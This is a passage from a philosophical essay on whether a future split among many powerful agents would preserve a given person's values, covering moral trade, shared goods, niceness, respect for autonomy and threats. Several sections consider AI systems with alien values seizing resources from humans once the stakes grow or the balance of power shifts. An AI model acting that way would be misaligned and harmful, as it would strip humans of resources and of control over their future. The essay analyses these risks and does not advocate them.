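Agents can gain from one another without merging. Each can keep its own resources and aims and trade only when both sides benefit. Such trades might give A much more than simply dividing the resources would, but they may work worst between agents whose values are nearly the same.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines moral trade as trade that is possible only because the parties' moral views differ. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul loses a little convenience and gets several hundred dollars a year for his cause. Victoria roughly doubles her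 effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

Opponents can trade too. Ord imagines two colleagues, each about to give $1,000, one to a campaign for gun control and the other to a campaign against it. If both think well of Oxfam, they would each rather see Oxfam get $2,000 than have their donations cancel out. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025) describes such deals as a way to turn zero-sum games into positive-sum ones by using the differences in belief that usually divide people.

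Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) applies the idea to control of the long-run future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to remove most of the suffering in the wild, even if most habitats disappear. If each side has a 50% chance of winning everything, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the expected value for each is 50.

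They could agree instead to get rid of about 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. The ecologists would keep the big, majestic species and some of everything else. Tomasik guesses that this might be worth 60 to each side, with no risk of defeat. If their values were exact opposites, no such deal would exist.

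Some agents would refuse even a good compromise. If an agent thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size, it values half of all matter only a quarter as much as all of it, so it would prefer a 50% chance of getting everything. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

### Hybrid goods

Two moral views are resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Forethought points out that this is possible even if each side's favourite use of resources is mostly worthless to the other. For example, hedonists might care only about bliss while another group cares mainly about wisdom. If each group took half of the resources and built its own ideal society, each would score the future at about 50%. A shared society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise might score, to use an invented number, 95% by both standards. This society would be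 a *hybrid good*, which both groups rate highly although it is neither group's first choice.

Groups can also gain by settling different regions of space. In another of Forethought's examples, most people have common-sense moral views and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians fill all the other galaxies within reach. Each group gets nearly the best future by its own values, and the utilitarians might achieve this through trade even if they start with very little. This works because the majority's values are satiable. If both groups had linear values, both would want the distant galaxies.

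Agents with linear values have less to gain from hybrid goods. As Forethought points out in *Moral public goods are a big deal*, two equal owners who each fill half of the universe with their own favourite good can at most double their scores by trading. A hundred equal owners could gain a hundredfold, but only from a good that was nearly ideal by a hundred different standards. A hybrid a tenth as good as each owner's favourite would still give all hundred owners ten times what their own 1% shares would have given them, though each would score the future at only 10% of the best possible.

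### Why similar values may gain less

Forethought suggests trade may suffer from a "narcissism of small differences". Annie and Bob both think spiritual worship matters most, but they worship different gods. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie's values sound much closer to Bob's than to Claudia's, yet she probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once, so they can't create a hybrid good that they both value, and they want the same resources for rival uses.

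Gains from trade can disappear when two agents want the same resources, as an invented example shows. Two people each own half of a city and half of a forest. Annie values the whole city at 10 and the whole forest at 2, while Claudia values the forest at 10 and the city at 2. If they keep what they have, each gets 5 + 1 = 6. If Annie takes the city and Claudia takes the forest, each gets 10. But if the other owner is Bob, who values the city at 10 and the forest at 2 as Annie does, any swap that helps one of them hurts the other equally.

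This matters for multipolar value fragility because its agents may differ only slightly from one another and from A. The finding doesn't hold for all similar values. If it did, trade would help least in the cases where the claim is most contentious. A simple model shows why the finding isn't general. Two owners with linear values each have half of the resources. Each values a unit of resources at 1 in its own favourite use, a in the other's favourite use, and h in the best joint use. Without a deal, each scores the future at (1 + a)/2. With a deal, each scores it at h if h is higher. Since h can't exceed 1, trade multiplies their scores by at most 2/(1 + a). The table gives invented cases.

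| The two owners | Value of the other's favourite (a) | Best joint use (h) | Score without a deal | Score with the best deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisters who rank music and mathematics slightly differently | 0.9 | 0.97 | 95% | 97% |
| Annie and Bob | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| A hedonist and a lover of wisdom | 0 | 0.95 | 50% | 95% |
| A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

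The sisters gain little from trade because each already has most of the value she could get, while Annie and Bob gain nothing because each thinks the other's favourite use is worthless. The difference between Annie's and Bob's views takes only a few words to describe, but it affects the value of nearly everything either would build. So small gains from trade are bad news only where value is already fragile between the traders.

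Very different agents can also have nothing to trade. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser both want steel. But in an example from Tomasik, a paperclip maximiser needs planets for their iron and carbon, while agents who want to run simulations of happy lives need stars for their energy. They can swap planets for stars even if both have linear values. This kind of trade depends on whether the agents compete for the same inputs, and agents with similar aims probably do so more often. Forethought expects some other grounds for trade to survive in an advanced civilisation, such as different preferences about location, timing and risk. Annie and Bob could trade if one were in more of a hurry. They could also pool resources for anything that both kinds of worship require, such as research on how to build devout minds.

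Agents with similar values may also find it harder to tell whether a deal has any effect. Ord distinguishes trusting that the other party is keeping a promise from trusting that it wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. If Victoria already cares about poverty, Paul can't easily tell whether she would have started giving more without the deal. This problem is worse between friends, whose interests often align, although friends may also find it easier to believe each other's honest answers. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible. These would help prevent broken promises, but they can't show what someone would have done without a contract.

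### Shared goods

The colleagues who give to Oxfam can trade because they agree about something. More generally, each agent may have a favourite that nobody else wants, while all of them place a little value on the same other thing. Forethought calls that shared thing a *moral public good*. Many people want it to exist for moral reasons, and they all get what they want whoever pays for it.

In the simplest model, each of N agents has one unit of resources and the utility function

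u = x + m·y,

where x is what the agent spends on its own good, y is what everyone together spends on the shared good, and m is a number between 0 and 1. An agent acting alone gains 1 by spending its unit on its own good and only m by contributing it, so it contributes nothing. If all N agents contribute everything, each gets mN. This is better than 1 when N is greater than 1/m, and the agents break even when N equals 1/m.

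A deal needs at least ten people if m is 0.1, and at least a million if m is 10^−6. Forethought considers this whole range plausible in *The value of moral diversity*, which uses the model to support part of its estimate of how many people should hold power. Forethought doubts that m is often much smaller than 10^−6, partly because people may not be able to tell an extremely weak preference from none.

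The table applies the model to a million people. The last column shows each person's score for the resulting future, as a percentage of her score for a universe filled with her own good. Without a deal, that percentage would be 0.0001% in every row.

| Value of the shared good (m) | People needed to break even | Gain from a deal among a million people | Score after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100,000 times | 10% |
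| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| 10^−6 | 1,000,000 | None | 0.0001% |

The middle row is Forethought's own example, in which a million people each own a distant galaxy and agree to build something they all value instead of copies of themselves. The deal raises each person's score for the future a thousandfold, but only to 0.1%, so it does not refute multipolar value fragility. In this model, the score after a deal is always m. But someone whose first choice is the shared good itself would score the future at 100%, because a million people who each care about her goal a thousandth as much as their own would have agreed to build it.

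The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which ten billion people with $10,000 each made no deals and built no new civilisations. If they all agree to give the same amount, each extra dollar per person raises ten billion dollars for new civilisations. This is worth 10^10 × 5 × 10^−12 = 0.05 to each person, twice the 0.025 she would get from spending a dollar on simulations. She stops buying basic goods at $100, when another dollar of them would be worth less than 0.05 to her. In total, they spend $1 trillion on basic goods, $99 trillion on new civilisations and nothing on simulations.

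The idea was applied to poverty relief before it was applied to galaxies. *Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020) gives the example of nobles who care very little about the poor but may still do well by their own standards under a heavy tax on all nobles, because each noble's payment comes with everyone else's. Forethought traces the reasoning to the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1962 that people might all agree to pay towards relieving poverty if they were sure the others would pay too. A commenter on *Moral public goods* was more sceptical, arguing that people who really wanted a world without extreme poverty would make more effort to coordinate, so perhaps they give mainly to see themselves as good. For such people, m might be close to zero.

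### Getting everyone to pay

Everyone who values a shared good would prefer the others to pay for it. One remedy is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires every signature, one stubborn or mistaken person can stop it. If it requires fewer, each person may hope the others will reach the threshold without her.

Forethought calculated how often such contracts would succeed if 90% of people had to sign. With 1,000 people and an m of 0.01, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people and an m of 0.001, it succeeds 99% of the time. But if m is 0.00001, it succeeds only 0.001% of the time with the same number of people, even though each would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900 to her.

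Better technology might not solve the problem of funding shared goods. An agent that expects a contract to fund a shared good could change its own values so that it no longer cares about that good, and then nobody would ask it to pay. If every agent did this, none would be left to make the contract. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people for goods they vote for.

It also proposes evidential cooperation in large worlds, which needs neither contracts nor taxes. The universe may contain huge numbers of agents who reason much as a given person does but are too far away to interact with her. If she puts a dollar into the shared good, which she values wherever it exists, her choice is evidence that they do the same, whereas spending it on copies of herself is evidence that they copy themselves, which is mostly worthless to her. She can't free-ride, because holding back is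 evidence that the others hold back too, and even a dictator would have this reason to fund the shared good.

The proposal relies on evidential decision theory, which many people reject. This theory counts what an act indicates about the world as well as what it causes. The proposal also depends on how closely distant agents' choices match a person's own, and on how often those agents want the same private good as that person. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor disagree about the size of the effect.

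Deals may not increase spending on shared goods if people have other kinds of preferences. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to charity, however much good each dollar does. If people always divide their resources this way, tying their contributions together changes nothing. In other cases, one ruler may spend more on shared goods than many cooperating owners would. Suppose there are 10,000 units of resources and each person needs one unit to satisfy her private wishes completely. A sole ruler would spend the remaining 9,999 units on the shared good, while a thousand people who each satisfied their private wishes first would spend only 9,000.

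### Which shared good gets the money

People may share some values with everyone and others only with their own group. Forethought describes ten people from ten different nations who value copies of themselves at 1, the glory of their own nation at 0.8 and *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, at 0.11. If all ten agree to make hedonium, each gets 10 × 0.11 = 1.1, which is more than the 1 they would get from making copies. According to Forethought, if the population doubles to two people from each nation, everyone will prefer to work with their one compatriot on national glory.

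This doesn't follow from the linear model. National glory would now give each person 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, but hedonium would give 20 × 0.11 = 2.2. Doubling every nation doubles the value of both deals, so it can't change which is better. It could still change what people do, because a deal with one compatriot is now better than making copies and much easier to arrange than a deal among twenty.

In another example from Forethought's work, people do choose the narrower good. In a world of ten billion, a billion nationalists from the same nation value its benefit at 0.01 and the universal good at 0.0001. Working together for their nation gives each of them 10 million, while a deal with all ten billion people gives each of them 1 million. The total population cancels out in the linear model, so a person prefers the narrower deal whenever her group's share of the population, multiplied by the value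 she places on the group's good, exceeds the value she places on the universal good.

Whether trade will favour broadly appealing goods therefore depends partly on how large the groups with narrower loyalties are. This matters for A because a broadly appealing good is often the one she is most likely to value.

### Trade with and without a share

If A has a share of the power, she can trade some of it for improvements in how other agents use theirs. Forethought gives the example of a minority that cares about the welfare of digital beings in a world where most people don't. If A owns 1% of all resources, and treating these beings well would take 0.1% of the other owners' resources, she can compensate them fully with about a tenth of her share and so influence how the other 99% is used. This works only where the others give up little by doing what she wants. Annie can't buy Bob's worship so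 easily, because Bob would have to give up the thing he values most.

Without a share, A has nothing to offer. Tomasik accepts that compromises reflect the power of the parties, whatever we may think of this morally. A then benefits from other agents' deals only if those deals happen to fund something she also values. If the two colleagues send their $2,000 to Oxfam, an outsider who cares about poverty gains. But an outsider who valued the public debate about guns may lose, since both campaigns might have left people better informed.

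Trade sometimes benefits an outsider more than the traders. Suppose A thinks that the value of a society is its bliss multiplied by its wisdom, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the hedonists and the lovers of wisdom stay apart, one half of the universe has no wisdom and the other has no bliss, so A's score is zero. If they build a joint society that reaches 0.95 on both scales, her score rises to about 0.9. Neither group shares her values exactly, but together they care about everything she values. If she also required freedom and neither group cared about it, the trade could still leave her with nothing.

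Deals can also make things worse for A. Forethought notes that people might pool their resources to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to keep huge regions of space as nature reserves, when someone outside the deal would rather they spent those resources on themselves. It doesn't expect this to outweigh the benefits, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. That is a reasonable guess about living humans, but less reassuring if agents 1 to n are AI systems that all depart from A's values in the same direction.

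### How much trade is likely to achieve

If nobody carries out threats that destroy value, Forethought expects trade to produce a mostly great future on moral views that set an upper limit on value, because others can satisfy these views with few resources. Some of these views are much more vulnerable if extortion is common. On linear views, Forethought thinks trade probably won't be enough. It would be enough only in the unusual case where one use of resources is good on both sides' views. If the best use of matter is very specific and different on each view, a compromise is unlikely to give either side much more value than it could produce alone.

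The prospects of a linear view then depend largely on how much its holders control at the start. Forethought guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist of the right kind, these altruists might end up with about 1% of the resources after buying what the easily satisfied owners don't want. Their share would have grown tenfold, but the future would still be poor by their standards.

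The later work on shared goods gives more reason for hope about linear values, because the gains from pooling resources grow with the number of people. It weakens the earlier verdict if many people place at least some value on what the correct view recommends. It helps much less if the correct view's best use of resources appeals to almost nobody else. And if value is fragile, even a slightly different version of the shared good might be worth little.

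In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Forethought reports that he raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then settled on 5–10% after studying them further. The estimate is an average, so it is compatible with a small chance of a nearly ideal future and a large chance of one worth almost nothing.

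## Interaction, niceness and respect for autonomy

Many people feel that a balance of power would protect much of what they value, even if none of the powerful agents shared their exact values. Carlsmith suggested possible reasons for this in his 2024 post, and readers replied with others. To count against multipolar value fragility, a reason has to explain why the future would be better by A's values. It isn't enough that the agents would treat each other better or have a healthier society by their own standards.

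### Checks on power

Carlsmith doubts that rivals would prevent extreme optimisation merely by limiting how much utility each agent can get (see the section on divided resources). Whether he is right depends on the kind of constraint. Take the B who values W at 11 per unit and X at 10, while A values X at 10 and W at 0.01. Suppose B's rivals seize a tenth of its resources. B fills the rest with W and gets 90% of the utility it could have had, while A gets almost nothing from what B makes. Now suppose the rivals leave B its resources but forbid it to make W. B then fills everything with X and gets 91%, while A gets 100% of the value it could get from those resources. Only the ban helps A, although B loses about the same amount of utility either way.

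The rivals also need a reason to impose the ban. Suppose ten agents own equal parts of the universe, each has its own version of W, and each cares about what the others build. They adopt a rule that nobody may make anything to which a majority objects. For each W, the other nine agents would rather see X, so they ban the ten Ws one after another and everyone makes X. The merged agent would also have chosen X, but these agents get there without agreeing on a common utility function. If each agent cared only about its own part, nobody would object to anything and the rule would have no effect. If most of them wanted the same W, they might ban X instead.

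A stricter rule would let any one agent block any new use of resources. This would mostly preserve the status quo, which might be good enough for someone whose values are satiable and already fairly well met. But it would be almost a total loss for someone with linear values, because most of space would stay empty.

### Correction by other agents

Carlsmith also suggests that agents with different values may "rub up against each other" in ways that lead to something healthier, rather than simply keep to their own parts of the universe. He thinks this intuition draws on ideas about collective intelligence and ecosystems, which a picture of separate rational agents may neglect. But he doesn't see why this interaction would make the future better for A.

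In a reply to Carlsmith on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Owen Cotton-Barratt tried to fill the gap. He wrote that if a single mind decides which values are correct and puts them into effect, nothing outside it can correct its errors, whereas several agents can correct one another.

Correction clearly helps when B has made a mistake by its own standards. Suppose B values W at 10.1, but would value it at 9.9 if it noticed a flaw in its reasoning. Anyone who pointed out the flaw would raise A's score from 0.1% to 100%, whatever their own values. However, Carlsmith's definition assumes that the agents optimise for their values on reflection, which should no longer contain such mistakes. Correction of this kind is a good reason to prefer many rulers to one if rulers tend not to reflect, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

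B may instead have no flaw to find and just want something different. The other agents will then push B toward what they want, which helps A only if their values are closer to hers on that point. If each agent has its own W, their values are closer to hers, because they all prefer X to B's W. If all the agents want the same W, they will try to correct anyone who proposes X.

Cotton-Barratt also replies that a variety of viewpoints helps to avoid traps in which a single mind fails to consider, or to care about, something important. Having many agents makes it much less likely that something important goes unconsidered. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of noticing some fact, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of fifty agents will notice it. Having many agents helps less with failures to care, because all fifty might learn that certain digital minds suffer and only one might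 care. A then benefits only if that agent can persuade the others or has enough power to act alone.

Cotton-Barratt concluded that value may be only somewhat fragile, in which case it helps a lot to get "more bites of the apple". This requires a further assumption, such as that agents will copy the results A likes best. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of having values close enough to A's that she would score its ideal future at 50%, and she would score any other agent's ideal future at zero. Her expected score is 5% whether there is a single ruler or twenty equal owners who each build what they like. But if the owners all copied the one whose results A liked best, her expected score would be about 44%, because there is an 88% chance that at least one of the twenty is close enough to her.

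So extra attempts help if the agents choose among the results by a standard similar to A's. People often do this with medicines and machines, since they largely agree on what counts as working. Agents who have finished reflecting and still want different things have no such reason to copy each other.

### Pressure to be prosocial

Many human values are prosocial, meaning roughly that they favour treating others well. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a world of many agents creates pressure to hold such values. Everyone wants the others to be prosocial, so everyone has reason to reward those who are and penalise those who aren't.

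A can't reward or penalise anybody in the no-share version. Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit of value to help someone, with a 50% chance of meeting that person again and receiving a favour worth 3. The expected return is 1.5, which is more than the agent gives up, so the agent helps. Helping A takes the same 1 unit and brings no favour. She benefits from the pressure to help only if it makes agents kind in general, including to those who can't repay them.

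Agents may have practical reasons to be nice to the powerless. Mistreating them may make an agent look like a risky partner, and being kind may be simpler than repeatedly working out who matters. Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, notes that conditions in our evolutionary and social history sometimes favoured niceness, which helps to explain why people now value it for its own sake. Scott Alexander portrays this kind of tolerance as a god called Elua who tends to outlast his opponents, though he admits that nobody knows quite how.

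But in a talk about the world after advanced AI, Carlsmith argues that good values may be inherently less competitive than "locust-like" ones, which maximise growth and power for their own sake. If he is right, competition that once made agents kinder could later favour those who spend nothing on anyone else.

### Goals and processes

Cotton-Barratt suggests another reason why fragility seems less worrying with many agents. People tend to imagine somebody specifying a precise goal when they picture a single ruler, but a process when they picture many agents, and nobody has to describe the results of a process in advance. For example, people can write a constitution without a detailed account of the ideal society.

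This may well explain part of the intuition, but it doesn't show that A would like the results. Evolution is a process with no goal, and it produced wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive. A process can also be as sensitive to small changes as a goal. Suppose three agents choose between X, Y and W by majority vote, taking two options at a time and dropping the loser. A values X at 10, Y at 9 and W at 0.01. The agents' preferences are:

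- Agent 1 prefers X to Y, and Y to W.
- Agent 2 prefers Y to W, and W to X.
- Agent 3 prefers W to X, and X to Y.

If they vote on X and Y first, X wins but then loses to W, and A's score is 0.1%. If they start with Y and W, Y wins but then loses to X, and her score is 100%. If they start with W and X, W wins but then loses to Y, and her score is 90%. The agents' values are the same in all three cases, so her score changes only because of the order of the votes.

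Cotton-Barratt also thinks that people's intuitions about many agents are some evidence against value fragility, and that people haven't fully applied this evidence to the case of a single agent. Someone who is comfortable in a world run by strangers should perhaps worry less about one stranger in charge. But someone convinced by the single-agent argument could instead decide that her comfort is a mistake. People's comfort also comes from a world in which most of them have some power and nobody can optimise very hard, so it is weak evidence about a world where neither is true.

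### Niceness

None of these arguments requires the powerful agents to care about A. If they do care, the case against fragility is much simpler. *Niceness* is an agent's direct concern that things go well by another agent's values. Carlsmith thinks that adding some niceness can fairly easily make value fragility false, especially when the values in question are satiable.

In *Being nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser), Carlsmith argues that niceness is different from having a better use for matter. A utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with pleasure might, with enough power, kill everyone to use the atoms in their bodies. Yudkowsky once asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens whose society he would want to change. Fridman agreed that he wouldn't slaughter them all to escape. On Carlsmith's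 account, a nice agent treats the aliens' wish not to die as a reason in itself to spare them, even though their values differ from its own.

Carlsmith recommends a modest form of niceness that includes helping others, on their own terms, when doing so requires little sacrifice. He rejects the extreme view that niceness requires agents to adopt everyone else's preferences as their own, partly because this would give weight to the wishes of sadists.

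How cheap it is depends on what A wants. Suppose B controls all resources, spends a share t on A's values and uses the rest for its own favourite, which is worthless to her. Let S(t) be A's score, and let k be the weight B gives to her score compared with its own. B then chooses t to maximise

(1 − t) + k·S(t).

If A's values are linear, S(t) is simply t. For each unit B gives her, it loses 1 and gains k, so it gives nothing if k is below 1 and everything if k is above 1. If A instead gets a score of 99% from a thousandth of the resources, B loses 0.001 by giving her that share and gains 0.99k. B therefore gives it to her as long as k is more than about 0.001, even if B cares almost a thousand times as much about its own aims as about hers.

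| A's values | Score from a thousandth of resources | Weight B must give A's score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1% | More than 1 |
| Square root of resources | 3.2% | About 0.06 |
| Satiable (99% from a thousandth) | 99% | About 0.001 |

If the agents who control the other 99.9% fill their share with W, a linear A's score rises only to 0.2%. Carlsmith similarly notes that if A's values are resource-hungry, some optimisation on her behalf may still give her little of the value she hoped for.

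With many agents, concern for A becomes a shared good of the kind described in the section on trade. Suppose a thousand equal owners each give A's score a weight of 0.01, and A's values are linear. An owner acting alone gives A nothing, because a unit is worth 1 to the owner if kept and 0.01 if given to A. But if all the owners agree to give the same amount, A receives a thousand units for each unit an owner gives, and those are worth 10 to that owner. The owners would then give A everything, and her score would be 100%, whereas a single ruler with the same weak concern would give her nothing.

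This result assumes that the owners are nice only to A. If they care about each other as much as they care about her, a unit spent on one owner's favourite is worth 1 to that owner and 0.01 to each of the other 999, for a total of 10.99, compared with 10 if it is spent on A. So if the owners are kind to everyone, a linear A gets nothing, although they would still give a satiable A her thousandth.

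There may also be too many outsiders to help. Carlsmith says he might wish to be nice to every ant and still never act on it, because he has too many other priorities. If each outsider needs a thousandth of all resources to be satisfied, there is enough for at most a thousand of them, but if each needs only a billionth, a thousandth of all resources would satisfy a million.

A may also not be among those the powerful are nice to. Yudkowsky once proposed that an extremely advanced AI system should do what living humans would want if they were idealised, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. He advised the programmers to include all of humanity rather than only themselves, for reasons such as fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith objects that the same reasons seem to cover AI systems that already share the world with us, at least if they have moral status. Excluding them because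 their values differ from ours would also justify excluding many humans, and in the end everyone except the programmers.

Nobody knows whether AI systems would be nice. Yudkowsky thinks niceness is specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and won't arise by default in AI systems in any form we would like. Carlsmith allows that this may be right and claims only that some human values plausibly include niceness already.

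### Getting A's values wrong

A nice agent, B, still needs to know what A wants. One commenter on the 2024 post pointed out that B's understanding of A's values may differ from her own, especially in extreme and unfamiliar conditions. There may not even be a clear fact about what would satisfy her in those conditions. B's understanding of her values is therefore another measure that can fail under extreme optimisation.

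For example, B might wish A well and set aside a thousandth of all resources for her. A is satiable, and this would be enough for her if B spent it on X. But if B wrongly believes that she would love W and spends it on that, she gets only a thousandth of what she needs, because W is worth a thousandth as much to her as X. Carlsmith therefore adds the conditions that the nice agent must know how to be nice effectively, and must not mix in its own values in a way that spoils the result for the recipient.

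The danger is smaller if A's values are satiable in a familiar way. If she mainly wants many people to have long, free and happy lives, B can provide these without searching for anything exotic, and its ideas about such lives may be fairly accurate. If her values are linear, B will want to find whatever gives her the most value per unit of resources, and it is most likely to misjudge her values in that search.

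B could ask A what she thinks of each proposal, although she may find unfamiliar futures as hard to judge as B does. B could also give A the resources and let her decide. This avoids relying on B's understanding of her values, but it gives A a share of the power, so the future would fall under the some-share version of the claim.

### Leaving others to govern their own part

Another commenter on the 2024 post suggested that agents might come to value such an arrangement for its own sake. In a multipolar world, each agent optimises intensely within its own boundaries but hardly at all outside them. An agent could endorse this on reflection and prefer that others govern their own part of the future, or even help them to defend it. An agent can pursue other agents' independence as intensely as any other goal, so this preference isn't a form of mild optimisation.

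The commenter thought values of this kind would not be fragile. That is true if A has a part of her own and either her values are satiable or she cares mainly about what happens in that part. In the version where A has no share, respect for boundaries doesn't help her directly, because the agents are respecting one another's territory. It could even prevent an agent who shares one of her concerns from intervening when a neighbour does something she abhors.

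However, A may value independence. Suppose half of her score depends on how far many agents govern their own parts of the universe, and the other half on what they build. A single ruler who makes only W gives her a score of about 0.05%. If many owners each make their own Ws, her score is about 50%, even though nobody shares her exact values and she likes nothing they build. In this example, the single-agent claim is true but the multipolar claim is false. Many people seem to care whether a society is free as well as what it achieves, which may partly explain why they find the multipolar claim less plausible.

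Carlsmith uses a story about the humans-who-like-paperclips to test how much this matters. They are law-abiding, kind and cooperative, and they mainly want to spend their own money on making paperclips. They stack boxes of them neatly in their gardens and living rooms. A liberal would say this is their own business, like stamp collecting or noise music.

Then the group grows. Its members are cleverer and more productive than everyone else, and they lawfully become more powerful than all other groups combined. They never break their promises or steal anyone's land. Other people keep secure backyards that are extremely large by today's standards, but most of the future's resources go to paperclips.

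Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste of potential, but a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their property. He compares the waste to one country beating another to uninhabited territory. The future could be close to ideal for an A whose values are satiable and who owns one of the backyards, but it is close to worthless for an A with linear values, even if she believes nobody has any right to stop it.

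An agent can believe that she should leave others alone without rating their future highly. Carlsmith thinks that a human who woke up among peaceful aliens devoted to paperclips should probably mostly leave them alone, even though the human would much rather have fun than paperclips. He adds that theories of what makes a world good usually cover the whole world, including the parts that belong to other people. He says that few people rank worlds only by whether everyone respects everyone else's boundaries, though one could.

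### The selfish individual

Matthew Barnett gave a real-world version of the argument in another reply to Carlsmith. A completely selfish person has very different values from the rest of humanity, which is billions of times more powerful than he is. It could easily take everything he owns, and he would find the result very bad. Yet he will usually keep his freedom and a tiny fraction of the world's resources, because of laws, moral norms and respect for other people. Barnett hopes that AI systems with different values from ours would leave humans alone in much the same way, even if they were far more powerful.

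The selfish man in Barnett's example does well by his own values because he has a share and wants little. An equal division of the world would give him one part in eight billion, which could support a comfortable life. If he wanted to fill the universe with statues of himself, he would achieve about one part in eight billion of his goal with the same share. The example is good evidence that a weak agent with satiable values can do well in the some-share version, but it doesn't bear on the no-share version.

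It also treats the rest of humanity as one group facing the selfish man, when each of them is an individual in the same position as him. His neighbours have reason to object if the state seizes his house, because theirs could be next. AI systems might have equally strong reasons to protect one another's property without protecting that of humans. Farm animals are a less encouraging comparison, because humans have overwhelming power over chickens and mostly don't leave them alone, even though chickens want very little.

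### Whether respect would last

As Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's view, only hard power and ethics keep agents from violating each other's boundaries. In the present world, the two usually support each other. Tolerant societies waste fewer resources on conflict and attract talented people. Carlsmith's example is the European scientists, some of them German, who worked on the Manhattan Project rather than for the Nazis. He notes that such benefits often depend on the agents having roughly comparable power.

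A comment on *varieties of doom* argues that humanism, the high value modern societies place on ordinary people, arose because ordinary people had become economically and militarily useful. Full automation would reverse those incentives. If AI systems can do all the work a society needs, its members will also have less reason to tolerate neighbours whose values they dislike. This explanation may leave out a lot, since people sometimes protect those who are of no use to them. But it is a reason not to assume that norms formed among rough equals would survive once a few agents had most of the power.

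Carlsmith still expects respect to have some practical value. He thinks humans and AI systems may well have comparable power, at least in expectation, during crucial stages of the transition to advanced AI. Agreements made then might outlast the balance of power if technology could enforce them. For instance, every AI system might reliably refuse to help its owner harm anyone else, though this would protect the weak only as long as nobody could remove the restriction.

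Agents may also stop valuing respect after reflection. The commenter who proposed it wasn't sure whether most paths of reflection would lead agents to reject it. An agent might find that it had respected others only because it was afraid of them or needed their help. Living in a multipolar world would remind undecided agents of the principle and might lead some to adopt it, but it wouldn't directly make anyone value respect.

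How well B's respect for A's autonomy protects her depends largely on the form it takes. Suppose B values each unit of resources that A governs for herself at 10.5. B leaves her alone while its best use for a unit is making X, which it values at 10, but takes her resources once it learns to make W, which it values at 11. As B's technology improves, B must value A's autonomy more for her to keep her resources. A firm rule against taking what belongs to others avoids this problem, but many people who accept such rules would break them if enough were at stake. Carlsmith notes that the stakes can quickly become that high when someone can fill whole galaxies with what they value most. The danger may be smaller for someone with few resources, since a powerful agent would gain very little by seizing them.

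Even lasting respect for property and law may not be enough. Carlsmith describes a world in which all the sentient agents eventually die, lose their property or fall behind their competitors, without anyone breaking the law. Love, joy and even consciousness could disappear this way. He concludes that such things will survive only if agents who care about them have enough power to preserve them, or if the universe happens to favour them.

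## Threats and competition

In most of the examples so far, the agents get roughly what they want and A dislikes the result. A plural future can also go badly for the agents themselves. They may destroy things to make their threats credible, waste resources racing each other, or lose out to rivals whose main strength is spreading. A single ruler with no rivals would avoid most of these losses.

### Coordination losses

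A loss is a *coordination loss* if all the agents would have done better, by their own values, under some agreement that they failed to make or keep. Suppose two agents are about to settle 100 galaxies, and each agent that hurries burns 20 galaxies as fuel. If both go slowly, each gets 50. If only one hurries, it gets 70 and the other gets 10. If both hurry, each gets 30. Each agent does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so without an enforceable agreement both hurry and 40% of the galaxies are lost.

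How much A loses from this depends on what the agents would have built. If they would have filled every galaxy with X, which she values at 10 per unit, her score falls from 100% to 60%. If they would have made W, which she values at 0.01 per unit, it falls from 0.1% to 0.06%, so she loses almost nothing. Coordination losses therefore matter most to A when value isn't fragile. Better agreements would keep the galaxies from being burned, but they wouldn't stop the agents from making W.

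### Threats

Forethought illustrates the problem of threats with Alice and Bob. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he thinks worthless. The animals may suffer if he refuses, and if he gives in, he loses whatever he would have done with the resources. Either way, he would probably prefer a world without Alice. If she had offered him a trade instead, he could have turned it down and been no worse off.

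Once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing by hurting the animals, so she has to commit in advance, perhaps by building a machine to do it automatically. Even a threat that usually fails can be worth making. If carrying it out costs Alice 1 unit and Bob's payment is worth 10, she profits on average as long as he pays more than one time in eleven. If he pays one time in five, she makes a profit on average but still carries out four threats in five.

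A small number of executed threats can cancel a great deal of good. Let t be the share of all resources spent on carrying out threats, and suppose that a unit spent this way is b times as bad for A as a well-used unit is good. If all other resources go to what she values most, her score is

(1 − t) − bt,

which is zero when t equals 1/(1 + b).

| How much worse a bad unit is than a good one is good (b) | A's score if 1% of resources go to executed threats | Share of resources that cancels all the good |
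|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 99 | 0% | 1% |
| 999 | −900% | 0.1% |

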